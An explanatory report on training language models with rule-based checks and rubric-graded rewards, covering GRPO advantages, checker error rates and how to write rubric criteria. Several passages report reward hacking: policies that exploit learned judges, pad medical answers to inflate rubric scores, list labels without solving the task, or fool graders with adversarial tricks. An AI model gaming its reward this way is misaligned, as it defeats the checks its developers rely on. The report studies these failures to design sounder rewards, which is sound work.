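# Combining rule-based and rubric-based rewards for open-ended language tasks

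## Rewards, rules and rubrics in language-model training

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of existing writing. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, an outside procedure scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward, the model in training is the policy, and each answer is a rollout. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats the choice of each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action, but the model often receives only one reward, at the end, for the whole response.

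At this stage the policy learns only from the reward, so the way the reward is calculated matters a great deal. A short program can check the answer to a sum or a piece of code, but in a letter to a patient it can check only details such as length. For tasks like the letter, developers have used a second language model to score the response against a written list of criteria, and some use these scores alongside program checks.

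### How a reward changes the policy

Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the workhorse for improving reasoning in language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs less computation. PPO compares the reward for each response with an estimate of the policy's expected reward, which comes from a separate network about as large as the policy. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each reward with the average for several responses sampled from the same prompt.

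The advantage of a rollout measures how far its reward lies above or below that average. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{d}$$

where *m* is the mean of the group's rewards and *d* is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. Suppose the policy has written four letters to the same patient, and the letters have earned 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0. The mean is 0.7, and the differences from it are −0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their squares add up to 0.36; a quarter of that is 0.09, whose square root is 0.3. Dividing each difference by 0.3 gives advantages of −1.67, 0.33, 0.33 and 1.00. (Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four. All the advantages then shrink by the same factor.)

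*COPO* (2025) describes training as raising the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowering that of the rest. When the reward comes only at the end, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a clumsy sentence in the best letter is reinforced as much as its finest one. Training can limit how much the model changes by capping the gain from shifting a probability in one update and by penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model. Many implementations leave out the penalty.

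Because rewards are compared only within the group, the effect of each reward depends on the others. If all four letters had earned 0.9, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from them. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most with tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the spread, so rewards of 0.65, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.73 produce exactly the same advantages as the much wider spread above. When rollouts are about equally good, a small scoring mistake can therefore decide which of them the policy moves towards.

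### Answers that a program can check

A rule check is a program that scores a response and always gives the same text the same result. It may compare a final number with the known answer, run code against unit tests, or count words. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly published family of models, named training on such checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In this method, a response gets a fixed reward if it passes and nothing if it fails.

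The best-known demonstration came from DeepSeek a few months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from rule checks alone, without first imitating worked examples. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where a program could find it. For programming contests, a compiler ran the code on prepared test cases. A second check rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between the right markers, and the two rewards were added together. The model generated 16 rollouts per question. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

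This crude signal worked partly because it rewarded any line of reasoning that reached the right answer. DeepSeek stresses another reason. It decided against using a neural network to judge reasoning problems because it had observed that policies find ways to exploit such networks during long training runs, and that retraining the network to keep up takes a lot of computing. An exact comparison with a known answer leaves far less to exploit, so training can go on for thousands of steps.

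"Rule-based" has two meanings in this literature. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a program computes the rule-based reward. OpenAI's "Rule Based Rewards", introduced in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), are written statements such as "refusals should contain a short apology", and a language model judges whether a response fits them. This report calls such statements criteria and uses "rule check" only for the program.

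### Tasks without an answer key

A program can grade a mathematics problem by comparing the response with the one right answer, stored in advance. It can't grade a letter to a patient this way, because thousands of different letters would serve the patient well. A good letter is one that the patient understands, that doesn't frighten them, and that makes clear when to ring the surgery, and a program can't check for these qualities by matching the letter against a stored text. Medical questions pose the same problem with more at stake. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a medical answer has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe all at once, so no final answer or test suite can settle its quality.

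In principle, one can check a research plan by carrying it out. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* why this does not work for training. Experiments are slow and expensive, and a policy needs scores for many thousands of plans. In medicine, no faithful simulator exists, and testing flawed plans on real patients would be unethical. Goel and colleagues instead drew on the way research supervisors find flaws in a plan before anyone runs it. They had a language model extract ten requirements for a good plan from each published paper, then had another model check the policy's plans against them.

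*DeepSeek-R1* also reports that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that a model acting as judge becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. For general requests, DeepSeek still used a learned judge, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage.

### Preference models, overall marks and rubrics

That learned judge was a preference reward model, for years the standard tool for open-ended tasks. To build one, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have people or another model pick the better one, and train a network to predict the picks. The network then gives any response a single score. DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs for its model of helpfulness. Another of its models compared each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and the company kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also kept the better and worse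 responses similar in length, so that the network would not just learn to give long answers higher scores.

A preference model has to infer what makes a response better from the judges' choices, and it may learn to favor length or formatting instead. Wolfe adds in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that developers lose fine control, because the judges' standards are spread across thousands of comparisons. A hospital that wanted its letters to mention dizziness could not state that requirement directly. It would have to collect new comparisons, with no guarantee that the model would learn the requirement from them.

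A simpler option, which needs no training data, is to show a capable language model the prompt and the response and ask for a score from 1 to 10. The instructions can state what matters, but the model still has to weigh everything at once, and a score of 6 doesn't show what the response lacked.

A rubric splits that judgment into a list of criteria, usually weighted, for one prompt or a whole class of prompts. Each criterion is a written requirement that can be judged on its own. A language model, called the grader, decides whether the response meets each one. The term comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe the finest-grained rubrics as those in which the evaluator decides only whether a response meets each criterion, not to what degree. Shan and Shao (2026),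 in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, see the main attraction of rubrics as a readable reward, since anyone can look up which unmet criteria account for the missing 0.3 when a letter scores 0.7.

Rubrics and rule checks also fit together easily. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, treat a rule check as a rubric with a single criterion, and *RubricHub* (2026), a large collection of rubrics, uses programs to score criteria such as word count. But a language model still grades the other criteria, and although a rubric gives it narrower questions, it can still answer them wrongly.

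### A letter about a blood-pressure tablet

In one example task, a model must write a letter of 150 to 200 words from a doctor's surgery, telling a patient about a new blood-pressure medicine, taken as one 5 mg tablet every morning. A rule checks the length, and four rubric criteria cover the rest. The last criterion has a negative weight because it describes something the letter should avoid.

| Part | Requirement | Weight | What the letter contains | Points |
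|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (rule check) | 150 to 200 words | none | 168 words | pass |
| Dizziness | Tells the patient what to do if they feel dizzy or faint | 5 | "Sit down, and ring us the same day" | 5 |
| Dosage | States the dose and the time of day | 3 | "Take one 5 mg tablet a day" | 0 |
| Purpose | Explains in plain words what the tablet is for | 2 | "It relaxes your blood vessels" | 2 |
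| Stopping | Tells the patient to stop once their readings are normal | −5 | "You can then leave the tablets off" | −5 |

The letter gets no points for dosage, since it never mentions the morning. Its advice on stopping is dangerous: blood pressure usually climbs again when a patient gives up the tablets. The usual scoring formula, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out, adds up the weights of all the criteria that hold and divides by the total of the positive weights:

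$$R = \frac{5 + 0 + 2 - 5}{5 + 3 + 2} = 0.2$$

This letter is the weakest of the four in the GRPO example, with an advantage of −1.67. Without the sentence about stopping, it would have scored 0.7. The two letters that scored 0.8 left out the purpose, and the one that scored 1.0 had no faults. All four were the correct length, so the rule check could not distinguish between them.

If the sum falls below zero, the formula sets the reward to zero. Mahmoud and colleagues avoid this by giving credit when a response avoids the unwanted behaviour and dividing by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The same letter then scores 7/15, or 0.47, and without the bad sentence it scores 12/15, or 0.80. These rewards are higher, but in GRPO the change usually makes no difference, because it adds the same constant to every reward in the group and rescales them by the same factor, and the advantage formula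 cancels both.

The methods differ only when the cut-off at zero applies. For example, a letter totals −3 if it explains the purpose, leaves out dizziness and dosage, and advises stopping. The cut-off raises this to 0, the same score as a letter that contains nothing relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula gives the dangerous letter 0.13 and the irrelevant one 0.33. This distinction is useful for training a policy that often produces bad letters early on.

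### What the reward stands in for

The surgery wants the patient to take the tablet properly and ring if something is wrong, but the reward measures only whether the letter has the right length and whether a grader marks the criteria as met. A letter could score 1.0 and still give the wrong telephone number, or frighten the patient out of taking the tablet, because no criterion covers either fault. A careless grader could also accept "one tablet a day" as a time of day, which would raise the score of the letter in the table from 0.2 to 0.5.

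Every reward stands in for something else. Even a unit test stands in for working software. Researchers call the measured quantity the proxy reward and what they actually want the true reward, which in practice nobody can compute. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without achieving what it stands in for. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that if every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, any difference in how the proxy and the true reward rank policies makes the proxy hackable, unless one of the two rewards is constant.

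The theorem shows that a harmful direction exists, but not that training will take it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to determine whether the trained policy will do well or badly. This is compatible with the more relaxed view of Goel and colleagues, who hold that a grader's scores may be imperfect as long as they push the policy in the right direction.

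Higher rubric scores do not always mean better answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a medical model whose rubric scores rose during training. Given the message "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the held-out criteria that physicians had written for the case. One was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

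## What a deterministic check can and cannot verify

In the example of the patient's letter, a program counted the words and a language model judged the rest. The surgery could have divided the checks differently. The dosage criterion requires a dose and a time of day, which are short facts that a program could compare with the prescription if they were first extracted from the letter.

### One criterion at a time

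For Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a criterion is verifiable when a model can extract the relevant content from the response and a program can check it against a known target. In symbols, the score for the criterion is

$$s = V(a, z)$$

where *a* is the value taken from the response, *z* is the target, fixed in advance, and *V* is a program that always returns the same score for the same pair. For the length of the letter, *a* is 168, *z* is the range from 150 to 200, and *V* tests whether the number lies in the range.

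A deterministic check needs something to extract from the response, a target to compare it with, and a simple program that can decide whether the two agree. With a letter's tone, there is nothing to extract. A research plan contains plenty to extract, but there is no target because nobody has run the experiment. Even with a target, no simple program can decide whether "it relaxes your blood vessels" agrees with a reference that reads "it widens the arteries". *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a method for training models to follow instructions, defines hard constraints as explicit requirements with a clear yes-or-no answer that a script can check. "Is the letter kind?" doesn't qualify because a script can't check it, even though it has a yes-or-no answer.

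Few tasks pass or fail this test as a whole. A program can verify the letter's length but not its tone, so a developer who labeled the whole task "unverifiable" would lose an exact check on length. Mathematics tasks can also be mixed. A program can compare the final answer with the key, but the designer may also want valid reasoning. In that case, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive, as noted in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, therefore breaks 300 tasks into 2,159 rubric items and chooses how to check each one. Programs check items such as whether a required file exists, and a model judges items such as the quality of a written answer.

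The more verifiable a criterion is, the more a developer can trust the verdict on it. But the list of criteria can still omit something important, such as the telephone number in the patient's letter.

### From a word limit to kindness

Even for a word limit, one of the easiest requirements to verify, someone has to decide whether "blood-pressure" is one word or two. After that, a program counts exactly, whereas language models count badly. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi et al., 2025) tested automatically written code and a reasoning model on picking which of two responses followed an instruction better. When the worse response broke only a rule about length, format or keywords, the code picked correctly 60.6% of the time and the model 31.5%. When it broke only a requirement of style or content, the code picked correctly 13.2% of the time and the model 48.1%. Scores can fall below 50% presumably because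 a tie earns no credit. Using code for the first kind of requirement and the model for the second gave 58.1% overall, better than either alone.

If the letter must cite the official leaflet for the medicine, a program can find the leaflet's web address in the text and compare it with a stored one. But a reader has to judge whether the leaflet supports the sentence that cites it. The requirement therefore contains two criteria, and a program can verify only the first. Formal mathematics has the same gap. Gupta and Joshi note that the proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

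The criterion "names two side effects" is harder to classify as verifiable or not. A program could count how many of the medicine's known side effects the letter mentions, but a plain keyword search would also accept "this tablet will not give you headaches or swollen ankles". The check therefore needs a step that picks out the effects the letter warns about before the program counts them. The list of known effects also has to cover other wordings, such as "puffy feet" for swollen ankles. The criterion is verifiable if both the extraction step and the list are good, but mistakes in either can make the result wrong.

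Whether a program can check that a response "is correct" depends on the task. In an exercise on 17 × 23, "is correct" means that the final answer equals 391, which a program can test. The letter has no single target, so a developer has to split "is correct" into separate checks. A program can check that the dose is 5 mg and the time is the morning. Whether the advice about dizziness is medically sound can't be reduced to a stored value, so a judging model assesses it.

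A requirement such as "is kind" gives a program no value to check. A developer could substitute "contains the word *sorry*", which any program can check, but that is a different requirement, and the policy would learn to use the word. Even an exact check can reward the wrong behavior when it tests a stand-in for the intended property. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models were supposed to work out a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels they predicted. After training, one model just listed labels, without a general rule, on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

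### How often rule checks are wrong

Three figures describe a checker's mistakes. Recall is the share of correct responses it accepts. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct.

Programs that compare mathematical answers tend to accept few wrong answers but reject many correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular ones on the output of a strong reasoning model. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged 86%, falling to 78% on a difficult set of problems and below 60% on general science. Such a program may reject "180 minutes" because the key reads "3 hours". Recall also fell as the models producing the answers improved, because they solved harder problems whose answers come in more varied forms. *TinyV* (2025) traces most wrong rejections to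 ordinary words in the response or the key. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses in that study's audit were correct.

A deterministic check can reject a correct answer for trivial reasons. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 known answers without changing their meaning, so every rejection was an error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two settings of the same software library disagreed on half of them. In the library's default setting, 93% of the failures came from spacing and punctuation, such as a full stop at the end. Real models do not produce these variants at the same rates, so the percentages measure how fragile the checkers are but not how much reward a policy would lose.

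Xin also found a checker that accepted wrong answers. It tolerated a relative difference of 0.01%, so it accepted any answer that was off by one once the true value reached 10,000.

Unit tests, too, err mainly by accepting faulty programs, because a test suite covers only some inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on a well-known set of software-repair tasks in which, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, a search found a known-incorrect patch that still passed the tests. Whether a check errs mainly by accepting or by rejecting depends on what it compares, and programs that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers.

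*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared rule checks with learned judges on 250 mathematics problems, half chosen because correct answers to them are easily marked wrong. Three models answered each problem, for a total of 750 responses. The published percentages are consistent with 386 correct responses and 364 wrong ones. The table's last column is recall minus the false positive rate.

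| Checker | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule check | 10.1% | 0.3% | 97.5% | 9.8 |
| Rule check, general-purpose library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 96.1% | 37.0 |
| Rule check, improved version | 68.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 68.4 |
| Language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 89.3% | 43.2 |
| Reward model, low threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% | 67.7% | 45.3 |
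| Reward model, high threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% | 78.5% | 44.3 |

The strict check accepted 39 of the 386 correct responses and one wrong one. It rejected four correct pairs of numbers because the model had boxed each pair separately instead of putting them all in one box. The reward model gives each response a score. When a score of at least 1 counted as acceptance, it accepted 354 correct responses and 169 wrong ones.

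The gap between a checker's recall and its false positive rate matters because of how GRPO uses rewards. If a checker gives a reward of 1 to each response it accepts and 0 otherwise, the average reward is its recall for correct responses and its false positive rate for wrong ones. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the policy learns only from the difference between the two. If the gap is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it is negative, the policy learns to be wrong. The lenient reward model has a much larger gap than the strict rule check, and the improved rule check has the largest of the three. The contrast between the strict check and the reward model therefore reflects one badly written program more than a general difference between programs and models. Tao and colleagues do not state how they decided which responses were correct, so small differences between the rows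 deserve little weight.

The calculation assumes that errors fall at random among the correct responses and among the wrong ones. Even when they do, accepting wrong answers seems to do more harm than rejecting correct ones. In coding experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarize, two checkers had the same gap of 0.3, but the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct answers and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones. It scored 20.8 with a perfect checker. Training can also lead a policy to exploit errors that are not random. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell almost to zero within 150 steps. Their remedy, stratified ranges, lets the reward model rank responses only within the band that the rule check has set.

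Wrong rejections do less damage than wrong acceptances, but they still hurt the trained policy. When Huang and colleagues added a small language model to recheck every answer the program had rejected, the policy's average score over six benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3.

### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, from 2024, brought a language model's verdicts on written statements into the reward for safety training. Mu and colleagues wrote 21 such statements, on matters such as threatening language and encouragement to seek help. A grader estimated the probability that each relevant one was true. The total reward was

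$$R = R_{\text{pref}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where *R*_pref is the score from a preference model trained only on helpfulness, each *φ* is in most cases one of these probabilities, and each *w* is a weight. The researchers fitted the weights on artificial examples so that an ideal refusal would outrank a preachy one, and a preachy one would outrank a harmful answer.

These are rubrics despite the name, because they are weighted criteria that a model judges. No program checks the response, even where one could. The example given for the statement "provides resources" is a web link, which a program can find. The accuracy of the verdicts depended heavily on which model graded them. On 518 responses that the researchers had labelled by hand, the largest model averaged 93.6% accuracy and the smallest 43.8%. The largest was right about threatening language 99.6% of the time, but only 82.9% of the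 time about whether a response fully complied with the request.

In a human evaluation, the model trained with this method avoided unsafe content 97% of the time and needless refusals 97% of the time, compared with 100% and 85% for a model trained on human safety data. Mu and colleagues expected more difficulty with subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, where explicit rules are harder to state.

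### Extracting a value and then checking it

Yu and colleagues at Huawei also use a language model on every criterion, but where possible they limit it to finding something in the response. Their tasks pair an image with a written question, for example about a chart, a geometry diagram or the number of objects in a photograph.

Before training, other models write a rubric for each question. Every criterion has a description, a weight and a label, either essential or additional. If a program can check the criterion, it is also assigned one of six verifiers, which cover text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and points or boxes in an image. The target is stored separately and never appears in the description.

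During training, the way a criterion is scored depends on whether it has a verifier. If it does, a language model reads the question, the response, the criterion's description and the verifier's name, and extracts a value from the response. A program then compares this value with the target. For example, if the response gives 2/3 and the target is 4/6, the expression verifier returns 1. If the response gives no value, the language model has to return an empty one, which scores 0. If the criterion has no verifier, the same language model judges the response, with a reference text provided, and awards 0, 0.5 or 1.

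The extractor never receives the target, because it might copy the answer from there instead of finding it in the response. Neither role receives the image, because a model that saw the chart might work out the answer itself and credit the response with it.

For the patient's letter, this approach would split the dosage criterion into a dose, with the target "5 mg", and a time of day, with the target "morning". If the letter says "Take one 5 mg tablet a day", the extractor should return "5 mg" for the dose and nothing for the time, and the program would score the dose 1 and the time 0. A grader that is shown "every morning" is more likely to give credit for the time even though the letter omits it.

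Yu and colleagues require the program to check a value taken from the response, not a judgment made by the extractor. Without this rule, anyone could make any criterion look verifiable. Their example is a criterion about a man's red hat and his position relative to a bicycle. The extractor would decide whether the response got both right and return "true", and the program would confirm that "true" equals "true". The check would still carry all the risk of relying on the model's opinion. By the same standard, a "yes" to "Is the letter kind?" doesn't qualify, because it is a judgment about the letter rather than a value taken from it.

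In one of their cases, the question was which part of a coal-fired power plant uses coal and water to make steam, and the correct answer was "Boiler". The response described the process at length and referred to "the main heat exchange vessel", but never named the part. The extractor returned an empty value, so the program gave 0. A judge decided that the description matched a boiler's function and gave full credit.

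Extraction still leaves room for interpretation. When a response mentions several candidates, the extractor has to settle which one is the answer.

### Testing the arrangement

To measure how often the grader accepts defective responses, Yu and colleagues ran it on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately defective ones, 250 of each of four types. The adversarial ones used tricks found by searching for weaknesses, such as burying the question in needless algebra and claiming that everything cancels. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary responses and false positive rates on the defective ones, in percent.

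| Setting | Ordinary (accuracy) | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| No verifier program | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Targets exposed | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |

On ordinary responses, the four settings perform almost the same, and the one without a program is slightly ahead. A developer who tested only on normal output would see no reason to add the extra components. The settings differ on the defective responses, but only modestly. With about three criteria per response, the 3.2-point gap between the default and the setting without a program amounts to at most about 25 verdicts on the adversarial set. Yu and colleagues argue that small gaps matter in training because the policy can repeat whatever earns undeserved credit.

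The default figure of 18.0% also hides a difference between the two routes on adversarial responses, where the extractor route had a false positive rate of 21.4% and the judge route 13.7%. The routes handle different criteria, so this doesn't show that judging would have been safer. But the extractor route's rate shows that many errors can still occur during extraction, before the program runs its check.

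Before training, the grader chose the right route and verifier for 82.0% of criteria and gave the right result for 71.7%. Yu and colleagues had several frontier models score sample responses, combined their verdicts into labels, and used reinforcement learning to reward the grader for matching them. Its accuracy rose to 95.0%, but ordinary supervised training on the same kind of data had already reached 94.3%, so reinforcement learning added little. Accuracy here means agreement with the frontier models, so any mistakes they shared would count as correct.

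They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on each of three datasets, once with a rule check on the final answer alone and once with the routed rubrics. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks.

| Training data | Rule check only | Routed rubrics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 0.8 |

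The paper's discussion describes the margin on OpenMMR as the smallest, but it is the largest in the reported figures. The gains are consistent, but they don't isolate the effect of routing, because the rubrics also reward intermediate steps and details that a check on the final answer ignores. No run used the same rubrics with a model judging every criterion.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to writing, because most of these questions have short answers and programs could check about 61% of the criteria in the grader's data. Peng and colleagues' evidence is closer to writing because it comes from text-only instructions. They trained a model using code to check some requirements and a reasoning model to judge the others, and its score on a common instruction-following test rose from 68.4 to 84.5. Removing either the code or the judge made the results notably worse. But they trusted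 code with only three types of requirement (length, format and keywords) and left the rest to the judge.

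## How rubrics are written

When a program can't check a requirement, the grader has only the criterion's wording to go by. The criterion with the most weight for the patient's letter, worth five points, was "Tells the patient what to do if they feel dizzy or faint". A letter saying "If you feel dizzy, take another tablet" would meet it, because the wording doesn't require the advice to be safe.

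### What a good criterion looks like

Teams that build rubrics for training have settled on similar rules. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires criteria to be atomic, self-contained and non-overlapping. An atomic criterion checks one requirement that a grader can judge independently. A self-contained criterion states the facts or values the grader needs. Criteria don't overlap if a response can fail any one of them and still meet the rest. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) gave human writers nearly the same rules in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, and added that the criteria together should cover everything that matters.

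A hurried author might have written the first line below for the letter. The other two lines repair it.

| Version | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Gives clear and appropriate safety advice | 5 |
| Repaired | Tells the patient to sit or lie down if they feel dizzy or faint | 3 |
| Repaired | Tells the patient to ring the surgery the same day if they feel dizzy or faint | 2 |

The draft criterion scores several pieces of advice together, so a letter that gives half of them gets either full points or none. It leaves the grader to decide what is appropriate. It also overlaps with the criterion about stopping the tablets, so a letter could lose points twice for the same fault. Under the revised pair of criteria, "sit down until it passes" earns three points and "take another tablet" earns none.

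In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a criterion constitutive if the grader needs only the criterion and the response to judge it, as with "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding". A presupposing criterion, such as "gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands", requires the grader to work out what the accurate explanation is. Four graders agreed better with a reference grader on constitutive criteria than on presupposing ones, with an average Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.72 against 0.61. Only 59 of the 5,386 judgments concerned presupposing criteria, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the writer of a constitutive criterion gets the fact wrong, every grader will consistently enforce the mistake.

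A good criterion should also separate good responses from mediocre ones. GRPO makes this a strict requirement, because a criterion that all four letters meet, or all four fail, doesn't change the advantages. Grading it uses a call to the grader without affecting what the policy learns.

Criteria can be split too finely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the study of the medical policy whose advice was buried in 10,000 characters, proposes using a language model to merge 20 to 30 atomic items into two to five broader dimensions. The grader then gives one verdict on each dimension. Responses can no longer earn credit one small item at a time, but the grader again has to weigh several things at once.

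### General and specific criteria, merits and faults

A rubric criterion can be specific to one prompt or a narrow class of them, such as "states the dose and the time of day", or general enough for almost any prompt, such as "is factually accurate". A developer has to write a general criterion only once, but general criteria used alone make a weak reward. Gunjal and colleagues found that a policy trained on a fixed generic list did worse than policies trained on a separate rubric for each prompt. They attributed this to the generic list missing the requirements and common mistakes of particular prompts.

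*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 54.7 over four benchmarks. After 500 steps, it averaged 54.8 when trained with one general grading instruction and 56.7 when trained with a rubric written for each question after a web search. Nearly all of the gain from the question-specific rubrics came from one benchmark, which also scores citations. Scores on the other three stayed about level or fell slightly.

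General and prompt-specific criteria can be used together. Shan and Shao have a model derive the rubric for each prompt from general principles. Zhang and colleagues include both kinds in the reward, weighting the general criteria 0.3 and the specific ones 0.7. Their shopping assistant scored 58.7 for helpfulness with general criteria alone, 67.6 with specific criteria alone, and 67.8 with both. Adding the general criteria to the specific ones did little for helpfulness, but it largely removed two side effects of the specific criteria, duplicate recommendations and invented product identifiers.

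Most criteria reward something that is present, such as stating the dose. Others penalize a fault, such as telling the patient to stop the medication. Rubric writers find the first kind easier to write because they can list what a good answer contains but can't foresee every way of spoiling it. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, the rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility still gets full marks. Policies exploit this shortage of criteria that penalize faults.

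Adding penalties to a rubric doesn't reliably help. *RubricHub* reports a score of 66.2 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, after training on positive criteria alone, and 63.2 after training with penalties included. The paper attributes the drop to graders judging negative criteria poorly. Gunjal and colleagues found no difference, and suspect that a model writing penalties in advance can't predict which mistakes the policy will make.

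### Rubrics by experts

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known collection of expert-written rubrics. It contains 5,000 clinical conversations, and Gunjal and colleagues report that clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for them, or roughly ten per conversation. The benchmark gives an overall score and separate scores for aspects such as accuracy, completeness and communication. Some criteria describe harmful statements and carry negative weights, so a poor model can score below zero. One open search model scored −13.0 in the comparison by Shao and colleagues.

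HealthBench uses expert rubrics to test models, but such rubrics can also serve as rewards. Rezaei and colleagues collected human-written rubrics for 1,500 everyday prompts, with an average of about 10 criteria each, and for 1,864 science and mathematics prompts, with an average of about 18. They trained one policy on these rubrics and another on rubrics that the model o3-mini wrote for the same prompts. The policy trained on human rubrics did better on seven of nine measures. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's, it won 46.4% of comparisons, while the other policy won 39.5%.

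The obstacle is cost. The two training sets together required 49,000 criteria for fewer than 3,400 prompts, and RubricHub covers about 110,000 prompts.

### Rubrics from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues wanted to use expert knowledge without paying experts to write criteria, so they gave a language model each question with a reference answer and told it to write 7 to 20 self-contained rubric items. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, and o3-mini wrote them for about 20,000 science questions. The published sets average 7.5 items per question. Each item is labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall.

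"Rubrics as Rewards" tests two ways of turning the items into a reward. In the explicit method, the grader judges each item separately, and the reward is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. In the implicit method, the grader reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives the response a single score from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1.

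One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total need of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units, but recommends only about 150 at first because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has two essential items (the formula and the 150 units), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. Suppose a response uses the patient's data correctly and calculates 780, but recommends giving all of it at once. It earns 1.0 for the formula and 0.7 for the data, so its reward is 1.7/5.3, or 0.32.

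The pitfall item in this rubric shows how easily a penalty can end up rewarding a bad response. Gunjal and colleagues say they word pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that a response earns credit for meeting them. But the published item begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A grader that took this literally would give the dangerous response another 0.9 in credit and raise its reward to 0.49.

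The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, with 16 rollouts per prompt. Compared with a policy trained on a single overall mark, the best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The implicit method did best overall. Since it also produces a single overall mark, its advantage must come from telling the grader what to look for rather than from the weighting formula.

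A further experiment used HealthBench prompts for training and held out 1,000 others for testing. The rubrics in the last three rows below use the implicit method.

| Source of the reward | Score on held-out HealthBench prompts (%) |
|---|---|
| Overall mark | 23.9 |
| Overall mark, grader sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
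| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

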